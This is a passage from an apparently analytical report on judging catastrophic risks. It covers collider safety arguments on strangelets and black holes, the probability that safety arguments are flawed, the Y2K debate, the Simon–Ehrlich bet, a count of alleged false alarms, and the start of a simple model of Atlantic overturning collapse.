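But lunar collisions differ from RHIC's in one important way. RHIC's two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest. A cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, and the products fly onward at nearly the speed of light. A fast strangelet would probably break apart in the lunar soil before it could slow down and start absorbing nuclei. Jaffe and colleagues allowed for this by dividing the number of lunar collisions by a million. The bound then depends on which collisions can make strangelets:

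| Collisions assumed able to make strangelets | Number on the Moon | Number after allowing for break-up | Upper bound on the risk from RHIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, older accelerator's energy | 10²⁸ | 10²² | 1 in 50 billion |
| Gold on iron, older accelerator's energy | 10²³ | 10¹⁷ | 1 in 500,000 |
| Iron on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹¹ | None |

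Natural collisions that more closely resemble those in the experiment are rarer, so they give a weaker bound on the risk. Jaffe and colleagues preferred the strongest bound because theory suggests that strangelets are more likely to form at lower energies and that iron is nearly as good as gold for producing them.

To avoid relying on theory in this way, Dar and colleagues assumed that only the heaviest nuclei at RHIC's energy could make strangelets, and only nearly at rest relative to the collision. In that case, no strangelets made by cosmic rays hitting the Moon would survive, so they considered cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. These collisions are rare, but slow strangelets from them would collect in the gas that forms stars and later consume the stars from within. About five stars per thousand years explode as supernovae in a typical galaxy, and Dar and colleagues argued that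 astronomers would have noticed if strangelets had raised that rate by half. This limited the chance of making a strangelet to 10⁻¹⁹ per collision, or 1 in 50 million over ten years of running RHIC.

The supernova argument also has a gap, because a strangelet might last longer than a ten-millionth of a second, long enough to stop in the material around a collider, and still decay long before a star formed. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000) identified further possible flaws in such bounds, though these did not affect the theoretical case against strangelets. Jaffe and colleagues conceded that, under worst-case assumptions, observation alone gives no fully satisfactory limit. They thought such assumptions bent the laws of physics and rested their case on theory. Strangelets are cold and loosely bound, while collisions are extremely hot, so producing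 a strangelet this way would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. One standard model predicted a single dangerous strangelet in 10⁴⁶ collisions.

The supernova bound was weaker for the LHC, which also collides heavy nuclei for part of the year. Dar and colleagues calculated that counting only collisions at LHC energies would cut the safety margin by a factor of about 50,000, so the bound on the risk from ten years of running would be only about 1 in 1,000. By 2008, measurements from RHIC provided better evidence, which Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) used in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, CERN's official safety report. Particles at RHIC appeared in the proportions expected from a furnace at about 1.6 trillion degrees, whereas tens of billions of degrees would be enough to break up a strangelet. The LHC's collisions would be at least as hot and would have a lower density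 of protons and neutrons from which a strangelet could form.

### Why black holes needed evidence from dead stars

Cosmic rays energetic enough to match the LHC have struck the Earth more than 3 × 10²² times. Ellis and colleagues calculated that this is equivalent to running the LHC's whole programme about 100,000 times on Earth, and that collisions on the Sun are equivalent to running it a billion times. For black holes, these numbers are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, again because of speed.

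*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) examines what would happen if microscopic black holes did not evaporate. Most would start with an electric charge, because they form from charged quarks. Electrical forces would slow a charged black hole enough for either the Earth or the Sun to stop it, so the survival of both is good evidence that charged black holes are harmless. A neutral black hole interacts only through gravity and would hit roughly one particle while crossing the Earth. One produced by a cosmic ray would pass through the Earth or the Sun and escape, whereas one produced at the LHC might move slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it.

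Giddings and Mangano therefore needed a body dense enough to stop neutral black holes. A white dwarf, the remnant of a star like the Sun, packs about the Sun's mass into a ball the size of the Earth. They used a bounding argument, with the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in the star. The result depends on the distance below which the extra dimensions strengthen gravity:

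- If this distance is less than about 20 nanometres (billionths of a metre), a black hole in the Earth would grow too slowly to matter before the Sun dies. With the smallest extra dimensions, one that had reached 100,000 tonnes would still need something like 100 billion years to double.
- If the distance is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes from cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see.

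The two ranges overlap and together cover every distance. In the most worrying cases the Earth might last only tens of thousands of years, but a white dwarf would be destroyed much sooner, because a black hole grows about 19,000 times faster there. Strong magnetic fields can keep the most energetic cosmic rays away from a star, so Giddings and Mangano looked for heavy white dwarfs with weak fields and listed eight, several of them more than a billion years old. Neutron stars, which are denser still, provided further evidence, but this evidence depended more on what cosmic rays are made of.

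This work does not automatically cover more powerful machines. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, repeated the analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's design energy. They considered natural sources of black holes that earlier studies had not, and ruled out stable charged black holes.

### Multiplying the bound by the number of people

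Kent, whose study of risk assessments also covered the atomic bomb, objected that the bounds on the risk from RHIC were not small given the stakes. With six billion people alive at the time, a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone amounted to 120 expected deaths, and a 1 in 100,000 chance to 60,000. He argued that no government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people.

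The first version of the Brookhaven assessment said that bounds as weak as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent complained, its authors removed the phrase and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never sought new approval based on the revised case, and in April 2003 its website still offered the original.

Kent compared the bounds with British rules for nuclear waste, which in effect reject any yearly risk above one in a million of killing about five people. Applying the same standard to the world's population gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Counting the future generations who would never live lowers the limit to about 10⁻²².

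Álvaro De Rújula, one of the three physicists who made the supernova argument, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population, but he did not explain how else to judge whether a bound is small enough. A better reply, which Kent accepts, is that the resulting figure of 120 deaths is an upper limit rather than a forecast. A bound is the largest risk that the evidence fails to exclude, and the true risk may be zero. People can also weigh a risk against the benefits of an experiment, which might include discoveries that save lives. Kent answered that this could justify accepting a risk but not calling it negligible.

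Kent asked whether the bounds were enough by themselves, and his arithmetic correctly shows that they were not. The case for RHIC therefore depended on the theoretical argument and on how far people could trust it. Kent recommended agreeing on an acceptable limit well before any such experiment and involving experts with no stake in it. CERN did not go that far in 2008. Four of the five people who wrote its safety report worked in its theory division, and one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, had also co-written the white dwarf study.

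### What survivors can observe

In 2005 the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a different problem with the natural-experiment argument. Nobody can be born on a planet that has already been destroyed. Even if natural collisions destroyed almost every planet, observers on the few surviving planets would all look back on billions of years without a disaster, as we do. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because evidence reaches only those in a position to collect it.

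The bias affects the evidence from the Earth and the Sun, and probably from the Moon, since turning the Moon into strange matter would release enough energy to kill everyone on Earth. It is strongest for vacuum decay, which would leave no survivors. It hardly affects the evidence from distant white dwarfs and supernovae, because people could have survived to see those stars destroyed.

To correct for the bias, Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence that would differ between a safe universe and a dangerous one even among survivors. For vacuum decay, they used when the Earth formed. Suppose that vacuum decay destroyed half of all remaining habitable regions every 100 million years. A planet that formed a billion years later than another would face ten more halvings, so it would be about 1,000 times less likely to last until observers evolved. Nearly all observers would therefore live on planets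 that formed early. The Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang, which is not early, so vacuum decay must be much rarer than this.

Tegmark and Bostrom concluded that natural catastrophes that would destroy the Earth happen at most about once in a billion years. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, report that they combined this result with the Brookhaven collision figures to limit the risk from accelerators to less than 10⁻¹² a year. This limit is reassuring, but far weaker than the 2 × 10⁻²⁶ that Jaffe and colleagues gave for vacuum decay over RHIC's lifetime. It also depends on a model of when planets form and on contested reasoning about what observers should expect to see.

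The same bias makes the fears hard to judge in hindsight. Project Syndicate's *Apocalypse Not Now*, an opinion article, treats the warnings as false alarms that wasted scientists' time and cost millions of dollars in lawsuits, and they very probably were false alarms. RHIC and the LHC have both run for years without harm, but anyone able to look back on that record would have to be alive, however dangerous the machines had been. The particle measurements from RHIC and the survival of old white dwarfs are better evidence, because people could have been alive to see a different result.

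### The chance that the argument is wrong

RHIC had been running for five years before anyone noticed this gap in its safety case. For Ord and colleagues, that illustrated a general problem. A report that puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the risk if its argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Either A is true or it is not, so the probability of X is the sum of two parts:

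P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true equals the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Therefore

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X given A. The report supplies only P(X|A).

Suppose that P(X|A) is one in a billion, that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that a flawed argument would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. Then

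P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw in the report. Halving the chance of a flaw would therefore nearly halve the total risk, while further calculations that reduced the report's figure to one in a trillion would hardly change it.

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often arguments of this kind fail, so Ord and colleagues used rough substitutes, including the rate at which journals retract papers. In a large database of biomedical research, the raw rate was about 6 in 100,000, but a statistical model suggested that it would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Most retractions followed honest mistakes. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious error is probably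 higher, though it may be lower in physics than in medicine.

Ord and colleagues also split an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, any of which can fail. Lord Kelvin's theory of the Earth's heat did not include radioactivity, so he estimated the planet's age at 20 to 40 million years. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb had the right theory but left a reaction out of their model. Calculations can be wrong even when lives depend on them. Hospitals, for example, get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong. Ord and colleagues thought that an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per simple calculation was reasonable for risk assessments. If each of the roughly 30 steps in the supernova argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing an error, which is far more than the 1 in 50 million probability it was meant to establish.

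Independent arguments reduce this problem, because a catastrophe then requires all of them to be wrong. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in a million. If they share assumptions, so that the second is wrong one time in ten when the first is, the chance rises to 1 in 10,000. It also helps to have other people repeat the work and to appoint a separate team to argue that the danger is real.

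Ord and colleagues praised the black hole study for combining several arguments. Black holes should evaporate. If they don't, they should also keep their charge, because the process that would neutralise them relies on much the same quantum principles as evaporation. The Earth or the Sun would then have stopped the ones that cosmic rays made. This charge argument is useful because it still works if the evaporation argument fails. If black holes are both stable and neutral, the white dwarfs limit how fast they can grow.

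Ord and colleagues nevertheless thought that the LHC needed further analysis. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the chance of disaster if the case were flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume such a low figure without a substantive argument.

Part of such an argument comes from physics. A mistake about white dwarfs would not make black holes stable or give space extra dimensions. If the chance that the LHC can make black holes were 1 in 100, and the chance that they would fail to evaporate were 1 in 1,000, those two conditions alone would bring the figure down to 1 in 100,000, well below 0.15%. Combined with the 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw, that would mean six or seven expected deaths, which would satisfy the limit of 1,000 but not Kent's much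 stricter standard. These numbers are guesses, and they leave out dangers that nobody has thought of.

### Does the formula prove too much?

Any argument that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world might be flawed, so the formula seems to rule out dropping pencils or doing anything else. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects a pencil with the end of the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to cause a disaster as dropping it, and the two risks cancel out.

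The formula is a rule of probability and does not prohibit any activity. The important value is P(X|not A), the risk that remains if the safety argument fails. Nobody needed a safety argument for a pencil, so losing one changes nothing. For a collider, physicists had described specific ways in which running it, but not leaving it off, could destroy the Earth, so the risks do not obviously cancel. But describing a mechanism is easy, and a determined critic can always add another assumption to rescue it. Jaffe and colleagues complained that "No limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions". Anyone who uses the formula therefore has to judge separately how plausible the mechanism was before anyone argued against it. The formula also does not determine how to act on a tiny probability of vast harm, which is a problem in decision theory.

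Ord and colleagues also applied the formula to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take a report's estimate of one in a billion at face value, and a 10% chance that the right figure is one in a million. The overall estimate still rises to about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

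## The year 2000 computer problem and the record of false alarms

In 1999, governments and companies were spending huge sums to repair the many computers that stored only the last two digits of the year. Nobody was sure how these computers would behave when 99 became 00. On 1 January 2000, the power stayed on almost everywhere, the phones worked, and most of the faults that appeared were trivial. People have argued ever since about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or no disaster was coming.

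This problem became known as Y2K, or the millennium bug. Some countries and organisations did much less about it than others, so researchers can compare their outcomes, which they could not do in the ozone case.

### Why so many computers could fail at once

Programmers left the century out of dates to save memory, which was very expensive in the 1950s and 1960s. They expected the problem to disappear as organisations replaced their machines and software, according to *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a 1999 report by a special committee of the US Senate. But many organisations kept the old programs.

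In 1999, a program could find the age of someone born in 1960 by subtracting 60 from 99. A year later it would subtract 60 from 00 and get −60. It might then stop, print nonsense or carry on with the wrong answer. Some errors appeared early, because programs also handle dates in the past and future. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, tells of a 104-year-old American woman who received an invitation to join an infant class in 1992, because she was born in "88". (Martyn Thomas, a software engineer, had led the consulting firm Deloitte's international Y2K work, so he was partly judging his own efforts.)

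The year 2000 fault could affect unrelated systems at the same midnight, whereas most software faults show up at different times in different places and people fix them one by one. A backup computer gave little protection if it ran the same program. Thomas describes a similar error at an aluminium plant on 31 December 1996, the 366th day of a leap year. The control system subtracted the day's number from 366, got zero, and could not handle the result. The plant shut down and some equipment was damaged. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its staff heard the news in time to override it.

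People also feared that each failure would cause others. A car maker whose own computers worked might have to stop production because a supplier's computers had failed, and power and telephone companies depended on each other. Such a cascade would keep growing only if each failure caused, on average, more than one other (a reproduction number above 1), and nobody had measured that number. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, said in June 1998 that he did not know whether to expect "a bump in the road" or a worldwide recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*.

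Embedded chips, the small computers inside lifts, pumps and medical devices, were the hardest part to assess. Thomas cites a British government report that put their number at about 7 billion in 1996, and research from 1997 in which around 5% failed tests. Many had no accessible software to repair, so owners would have had to replace the equipment.

### What it cost and what went wrong

The committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), cites cost estimates of about $100 billion for the United States and $320 billion to $500 billion for the world. The figures are rough because organisations had no agreed way of counting the cost.

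The committee knew of hundreds of faults after the date change and judged that none had caused serious disruption. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down. A video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250 for renting a film for 100 years. The Pentagon could not process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours, which Thomas blames on a faulty repair. He also lists 15 reactor shutdowns in four countries, whereas the committee reported mostly minor faults at nuclear plants. It also reported a failure in Ukraine that cut power generation by 45%. The committee could not verify every incident or confirm that the date change had caused each one. In its long list of incidents, the committee described only one failure as cascading, on power lines in Pakistan.

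One British fault, which Thomas calls serious, affected a computer system used in nine hospitals. From January 2000 the system miscalculated women's dates of birth, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. Nobody noticed until a health visitor in Yorkshire saw that an unusual number of babies had the condition.

### Comparing those who repaired with those who waited

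In *The last word on Y2K*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (2000) told a parable about a medieval German town that paid rat preventers a great deal of money. No rats appeared, and the town's leaders complained that they had paid for nothing. The preventers may have done their job, or there may never have been many rats coming. Knowing what happened in a town that hired nobody would help distinguish between these explanations.

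*The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) compares places that prepared heavily for the bug with places that did little. John Quiggin, an Australian economist, had publicly doubted the danger in 1999. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. The United States and Australia planned to evacuate non-essential embassy staff from some unprepared countries. Yet Italy had no serious failures, and neither did Eastern Europe, which had almost entirely ignored the problem. Schools and small businesses that had done little, including those in countries that had spent heavily, also reopened in January 2000 with few problems.

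Quiggin concluded that most of the money spent on the Y2K problem was wasted. He would have repaired the few systems that had to run continuously and left the rest until something broke, a policy he calls "fix on failure". An American presidential council unintentionally supported him when it explained why so few small firms had reported trouble. It noted that over 70% of companies in surveys had experienced Y2K faults before 2000 and had fixed almost all of them without the public noticing.

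Defenders of the spending reply that the late starters benefited from everyone else's work. In 1996, repairing business software cost an estimated $1 to $2 per line of code, and experts expected the cost to rise above $4. According to Thomas, automated tools instead cut it to a few cents. A supplier that corrected a program for American customers could send the same correction to Italian ones. The Senate committee adds that multinational companies had pushed their host countries to prepare, and that many countries turned their clocks back, switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on duty.

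Thomas reproduces figures showing that Italy also spent money on Y2K, about $97 per telephone line in 1999, compared with $195 in the United States. Telephone lines were a rough stand-in for the number of computers. The figures leave out earlier years, when the United States was far ahead, so the total gap was probably wider. The Senate committee notes that some analysts thought Denmark and the Netherlands had spent as much per person as the United States, so Quiggin also goes too far when he writes that the countries of Europe "had done little or nothing".

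Quiggin answered some of these objections. He argued that the usual excuse, that other countries used fewer computers, might work for very poor countries but not for Italy, and that older systems should have been the most vulnerable. If the danger lay in many individual devices, repairs in America could not have protected lifts in Naples. If countries could safely wait for others to develop repairs, Australia should have done the same.

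The point about lifts is a strong objection to the fear of embedded chips, but not to the fear of faulty software, because a repair made once can be used in every copy of a program. Waiting might have suited Australia, but not everyone could have waited, since somebody had to make the first repairs. Quiggin's comparison therefore shows that a country gained little by doing much more than Italy once others had made those repairs, but not what would have happened if nobody had made them.

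The faults that engineers found in advance are better evidence of what would have happened without repairs. A Swedish nuclear reactor shut down when its operators set the computers' clocks forward to 2000. In a similar test at a Chrysler car plant, the security system locked everyone in or out. About 10% of Visa's card machines could not handle cards that expired after 1999. Leaving all such faults in place would have been expensive, but a reactor that shuts down is usually safe, and people can force a locked door. These failures would have caused a catastrophe only if they had spread from one system to another, and Thomas himself concluded that systems depended on one another less than people had feared.

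Embedded chips caused far fewer problems than expected. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2–3% would fail, but tests in the last quarter of 1999 suggested a rate of 0.001%. With 7 billion chips, the earlier projection implied at least 140 million failures and the later one about 70,000. Industrial controllers were more vulnerable than the average chip. The food company Kraft tested 832 and found date problems in about three, or 0.4%. Even so, the fear of mass chip failure was a false alarm, and engineers discovered this by testing before the date arrived. Repairs to business software did prevent harm, though probably many separate failures rather than one catastrophe.

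The episode also suggests how people could have judged the problem better in advance. Quiggin thinks the evidence was decisive by mid-1999, because many organisations had already begun their 2000 financial year without any critical failures. Those early starts tested accounting software well, but not clocks in machinery. In a later blog post, *An echo of Y2K* (2009), he complained that nobody had made a serious scientific study of the problem, and that the big decisions relied on anecdotes and on consultants who stood to profit. Testing a large random sample of chips in 1997 would have cost very little compared with $100 billion.

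A House of Representatives subcommittee defended federal spending by comparing it with spending by private firms. Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) reports that the subcommittee's chairman, Stephen Horn, argued that company boards would not have allowed waste on this scale. But Quiggin points out that the boards faced lopsided incentives. A manager who repaired too little risked lawsuits and blame, while one who repaired too much could credit the repairs when nothing went wrong. Because the firms all faced the same pressure to overspend, their choices are not independent evidence that the spending was sensible.

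The New Zealand journalist Chris Barton reported that the market research company IDC put the worldwide cost of overstating the problem at $70 billion. This is about a fifth of IDC's estimate of total spending, so by IDC's figures most of the money was not wasted. The head of New Zealand's Y2K commission objected that $70 billion was too high, because IDC had relied on countries such as Bulgaria and Vietnam, which depended less on technology.

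Spending more than turns out to be necessary can still be reasonable as insurance. American output in 1999 was about $9.6 trillion, so a recession that reduced a year's output by 5% would have cost about $480 billion. If avoiding such a recession had been the only benefit, spending $100 billion would have been worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of one by at least about 21 percentage points. The first repairs, to banks and power companies, might have met that standard, but the last ones, to office equipment, almost certainly did not.

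### The case against predictions of doom

Several writers argue that warnings of catastrophe are usually exaggerated. The best known include the economist Julian Simon, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky and Matt Ridley, whose list of failed predictions includes Y2K. They mainly object that such warnings leave out how people will respond. When a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, so people use less of it, look for more and invent substitutes. Wildavsky added that societies become safer mainly by trying things and correcting their mistakes. Banning a technology in advance prevents some accidents, but it also keeps people from learning how to make it safe and from using it to reduce other dangers.

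In *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013), the American policy researcher Adam Thierer applies this reasoning to the internet. He breaks a typical warning into a frightening situation, a claim that some action will cause it, and a conclusion that people must not take that action. One example is the argument that violent video games make children violent and that governments should therefore restrict them. Thierer objects that the evidence for a causal link is disputed, that upbringing may matter more, that children vary in how they react, and that parents have milder remedies. He also argues that such panics divert attention from more serious risks. He prefers education and resilience, the ability to cope with problems as they arise, to regulation in advance.

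Quiggin's fix-on-failure policy applies this kind of resilience to software. It works when people notice a failure quickly and can undo the damage. Most Y2K faults met both conditions, but the hospital error did not, because the wrong results looked normal. A fast-spreading infection would not meet them either.

Critics of warnings also argue that because nearly all past predictions of catastrophe have failed, the next one will probably fail too. This argument relies on the base rate, which is how often something happens in similar cases. The base rate is a sensible place to start, but even a long record of false alarms leaves more risk than it may seem. Suppose that 50 similar warnings have all proved false. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the chance of something that has not yet happened, gives a chance of 1 in 52, or about 2%, that the next warning will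 prove true. The formula is crude, but a 2% chance of millions of deaths would be far too high to ignore, even if people could reasonably ignore the same chance of a minor nuisance.

### The wager between Simon and Ehrlich

Critics often cite Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book *The Population Bomb* as a false alarm. Ehrlich predicted mass starvation and wrote that events leading to the dissolution of India "as a viable nation" were already under way. The world's population did keep growing, and has doubled in about 50 years. But Ridley points out that food production grew even faster, helped by better seeds, fertilisers and irrigation. Population also grew less than Ehrlich had predicted. Its growth rate fell by half, mainly because parents had fewer children once more children survived.

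Another influential book, *The Limits to Growth* (1972), warned that several metals could run out by 1992 if their use kept growing exponentially. If the known reserves of a metal would last 100 years at the present rate of use, they will last only 46 years if use grows by 3% a year. Five times those reserves would last only 92 years. The arithmetic is correct and makes new discoveries look almost useless, but it assumes that use will keep growing at the same rate however expensive the metal becomes. It also treats reserves as all the metal there is, when they are only the known deposits worth mining at current prices.

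Simon challenged Ehrlich to bet on the matter in 1980. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and agreed on a notional purchase of $1,000. If the metals cost more in 1990 after allowing for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would. The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but all five metals became cheaper in real terms. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

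Simon's win is good evidence that a growing population does not automatically make raw materials scarcer. But he was also lucky that the bet began in 1980, when metal prices were high. Economists later reran the bet for other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. The bet also did not cover the original prediction, which was famine, and even a long fall in metal prices would not have ruled out that danger.

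The result also depended on prices. As copper became more expensive, mining companies and their customers had reason to find more of it or use less. Nobody buys or sells the ozone layer, so its destruction did not make spray cans more expensive, and companies had little reason to act until governments intervened. Responding to higher prices by opening a mine or developing a substitute also takes years. That is fast enough for a metal whose use doubles every 23 years (3% annual growth), but not for a disease whose cases double every three days.

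### A count of 88 alleged false alarms

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tried to count how many supposed false alarms really were false. They searched the literature for health and environmental cases that someone had called over-regulation or an unfounded scare, and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases, most of them from a few sources, including books by Wildavsky and other critics.

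They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67–95%) that the risk did not exist. They looked first for assessments by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then for national reviews, and then at articles in scientific journals. The chapter lists a verdict for every case, which gives these totals:

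| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Regulators never acted on the alarm | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

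Only 4 of the 88, or 4.5%, were genuine by this definition:

- **Southern corn leaf blight.** In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected this crop disease to devastate the harvest again. The disease returned but did much less damage.
- **Swine flu.** In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against an epidemic that never came.
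- **Saccharin.** From 1977 the United States required a cancer warning on this sweetener. It causes bladder cancer in rats, but apparently by a process that does not occur in people.
- **Food irradiation.** American regulators were slow to allow radiation to kill germs in food, although reviews found the food safe to eat.

The swine flu case shows how hard it can be to avoid a false alarm. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill in January 1976, and one died. The virus resembled the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918–1919, and until then every new flu strain had caused a major epidemic. One government adviser suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the disease spread. The head of the Center for Disease Control thought distribution would then take too long. In the 1957 epidemic, only about a quarter of the vaccine had reached people before the massive outbreaks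 began.

There was also evidence that the virus might be mild. British researchers gave it to six volunteers, and only four developed even minor symptoms. Hansen and Tickner think the decision to vaccinate was defensible but that officials should have listened more to dissenters. The government stopped the programme in December, after reports that vaccinated people were developing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, more often than others. About one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people had it, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people.

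Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings. Their figures do not support such a broad claim, because they checked a list of complaints about regulation, not a representative sample of regulations or warnings. The result shows that critics often chose poor examples, such as second-hand smoke and lung cancer, but it does not show how often precautions turn out to be unnecessary.

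The definition also excludes false alarms that frightened the public but did not lead to regulation, such as the scare over the MMR vaccine and autism. Large studies found no link, and fewer British children received the vaccine because of the scare. Excluding such cases makes sense in a study of over-regulation, but not in an estimate of how often warnings are wrong. If all 11 unregulated alarms and all 32 unsettled ones proved false, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 47, or 53% of the cases. That is an upper limit for those three groups, since some of the risks may be real, but it shows how much the share of false alarms depends on the definition.

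It is also hard to move harmless products out of the unsettled group. The International Agency for Research on Cancer requires strong evidence before it classifies a substance as probably not causing cancer in humans, and Hansen and Tickner note that it had done so only once. This strict standard helps protect health, but it leaves many false alarms unsettled for decades.

Deciding that a risk was real also involves judgement. Ridley calls acid rain a minor nuisance, citing an American research programme's 1990 finding that forests in North America were not in general decline. Hansen and Tickner call the risk real, citing the same programme's 1996 finding of harm to some high-altitude forests. Both accounts of the evidence are correct, but Ridley is testing a prediction that forests would die, while Hansen and Tickner are testing whether acid rain harmed any forests. Y2K could be a false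 alarm by Ridley's test and a real risk by theirs.

Hansen and Tickner were not neutral, since the European Environment Agency published their chapter in a series that argues for acting earlier on warnings. Ridley and Thierer leaned the other way. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that their classification is partly subjective, but they list every verdict, so others can check it.

### The warnings nobody counted

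Estimating how often warnings prove right would require a list of all warnings, compiled without knowing how each turned out, and neither side has one. The first volume of the agency's series contained only cases in which authorities had ignored a warning and harm followed, while Ridley's examples are mostly warnings that proved wrong. Readers of the two collections could therefore differ widely on how far to trust the next warning.

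Even a complete list of past warnings would be hard to score. People forget many false warnings, which makes warnings look more reliable than they are, but prevented catastrophes can look like false alarms. The result also depends on which warnings count as similar. A prophecy based on the Mayan calendar and a chemist's calculation about chlorine both predict disaster, but the prophecy's failure gives no reason to doubt the calculation. In this report's cases, biologists were wrong about altered gut bacteria and chemists were right about CFCs, though both groups were experts describing a specific mechanism.

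A better list would still be useful for disasters that leave most people alive. People have recorded pandemics, famines and industrial accidents for centuries, so an assessor can estimate how often they happen and how often experts saw them coming. A catastrophe that killed everyone would never appear in such a list, because nobody would be left to record it. The same selection effect weakens the safety case for colliders. After a century, survivors would see the same clean record whether the risk had been 1% a year or one in a million. The failure of every past prediction of human extinction is therefore very weak evidence against a new one, and critics need to show what is wrong with the mechanism it describes.

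## Forecasting a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation

The date of a climate tipping point is hard to predict, unlike that of the year 2000 bug, where only the amount of harm was uncertain. Researchers have tried hardest to predict the date for the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC), a system of ocean currents that could collapse as burning fossil fuels warms the planet.

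The AMOC carries warm, salty water north near the surface. In the far North Atlantic, the water cools, becomes dense enough to sink, and flows back south at depth. The heat it releases helps keep Europe mild. According to *Recent and early 20th century destabilization of the subpolar North Atlantic*, a collapse could cool the region, make western Europe's climate more seasonal, and shift rainfall around the world.

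Salty water sinks more readily than fresh water, and the circulation carries salt north. If rain or melting ice dilutes the northern surface water, less of it sinks. The current then slows and delivers less salt, which leaves the north fresher still. Because of this feedback, the circulation may have two stable states, a strong one that maintains its own salt supply and a collapsed one in which the northern water stays too fresh to sink. The American oceanographer Henry Stommel found both states in 1961 in a model with only two boxes of water.

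### A model with two states

The simplest equation that behaves this way is

dx/dt = a + x − x³

Here x is the strength of the circulation. Positive values mean the circulation is strong, and negative values mean it has collapsed. The parameter a stands for outside conditions and falls as fresh water enters the northern Atlantic. The numbers have no physical units.

The circulation stays constant where dx/dt is zero. When a = 0, this happens at x = 1, x = 0 and x = −1. The states at 1 and −1 are stable, but the one at 0 is unstable, so any small push away from it grows.

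As a falls, the strong state and the balance point move towards each other until they meet and disappear where 3x² = 1, at x = 0.577 and a = −0.385. Mathematicians call this a fold, or saddle-node, bifurcation. If a falls slightly further, to −0.39, the only state left is near x = −1.16, and the circulation collapses to it.

Returning a to −0.38 makes the strong state possible again, but the circulation stays collapsed because the collapsed state is also stable there. Even at a = 0, the circulation remains at x = −1. It recovers only when a rises above +0.385, where the collapsed state disappears. This is hysteresis, as in the example of the polluted lake.

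### Slower recovery as a warning

Weather constantly disturbs the ocean. In the model, a small disturbance to the strong state shrinks at a rate α = 3x² − 1. This rate falls to zero at the tipping point, so recovery gets slower as the tipping point approaches, which researchers call critical slowing down. Disturbances then last longer and pile up, so the variance of the measurements rises. Each measurement also looks more like the one before, so their autocorrelation rises. If the random shocks have a constant strength σ and the measurements are Δt apart, then

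variance = σ² / 2α

autocorrelation = e^(−αΔt)

With measurements one time unit apart, the model gives these values:

| a | Strong state x | Recovery rate α | Time to halve a shock | Variance, compared with a = 0 | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
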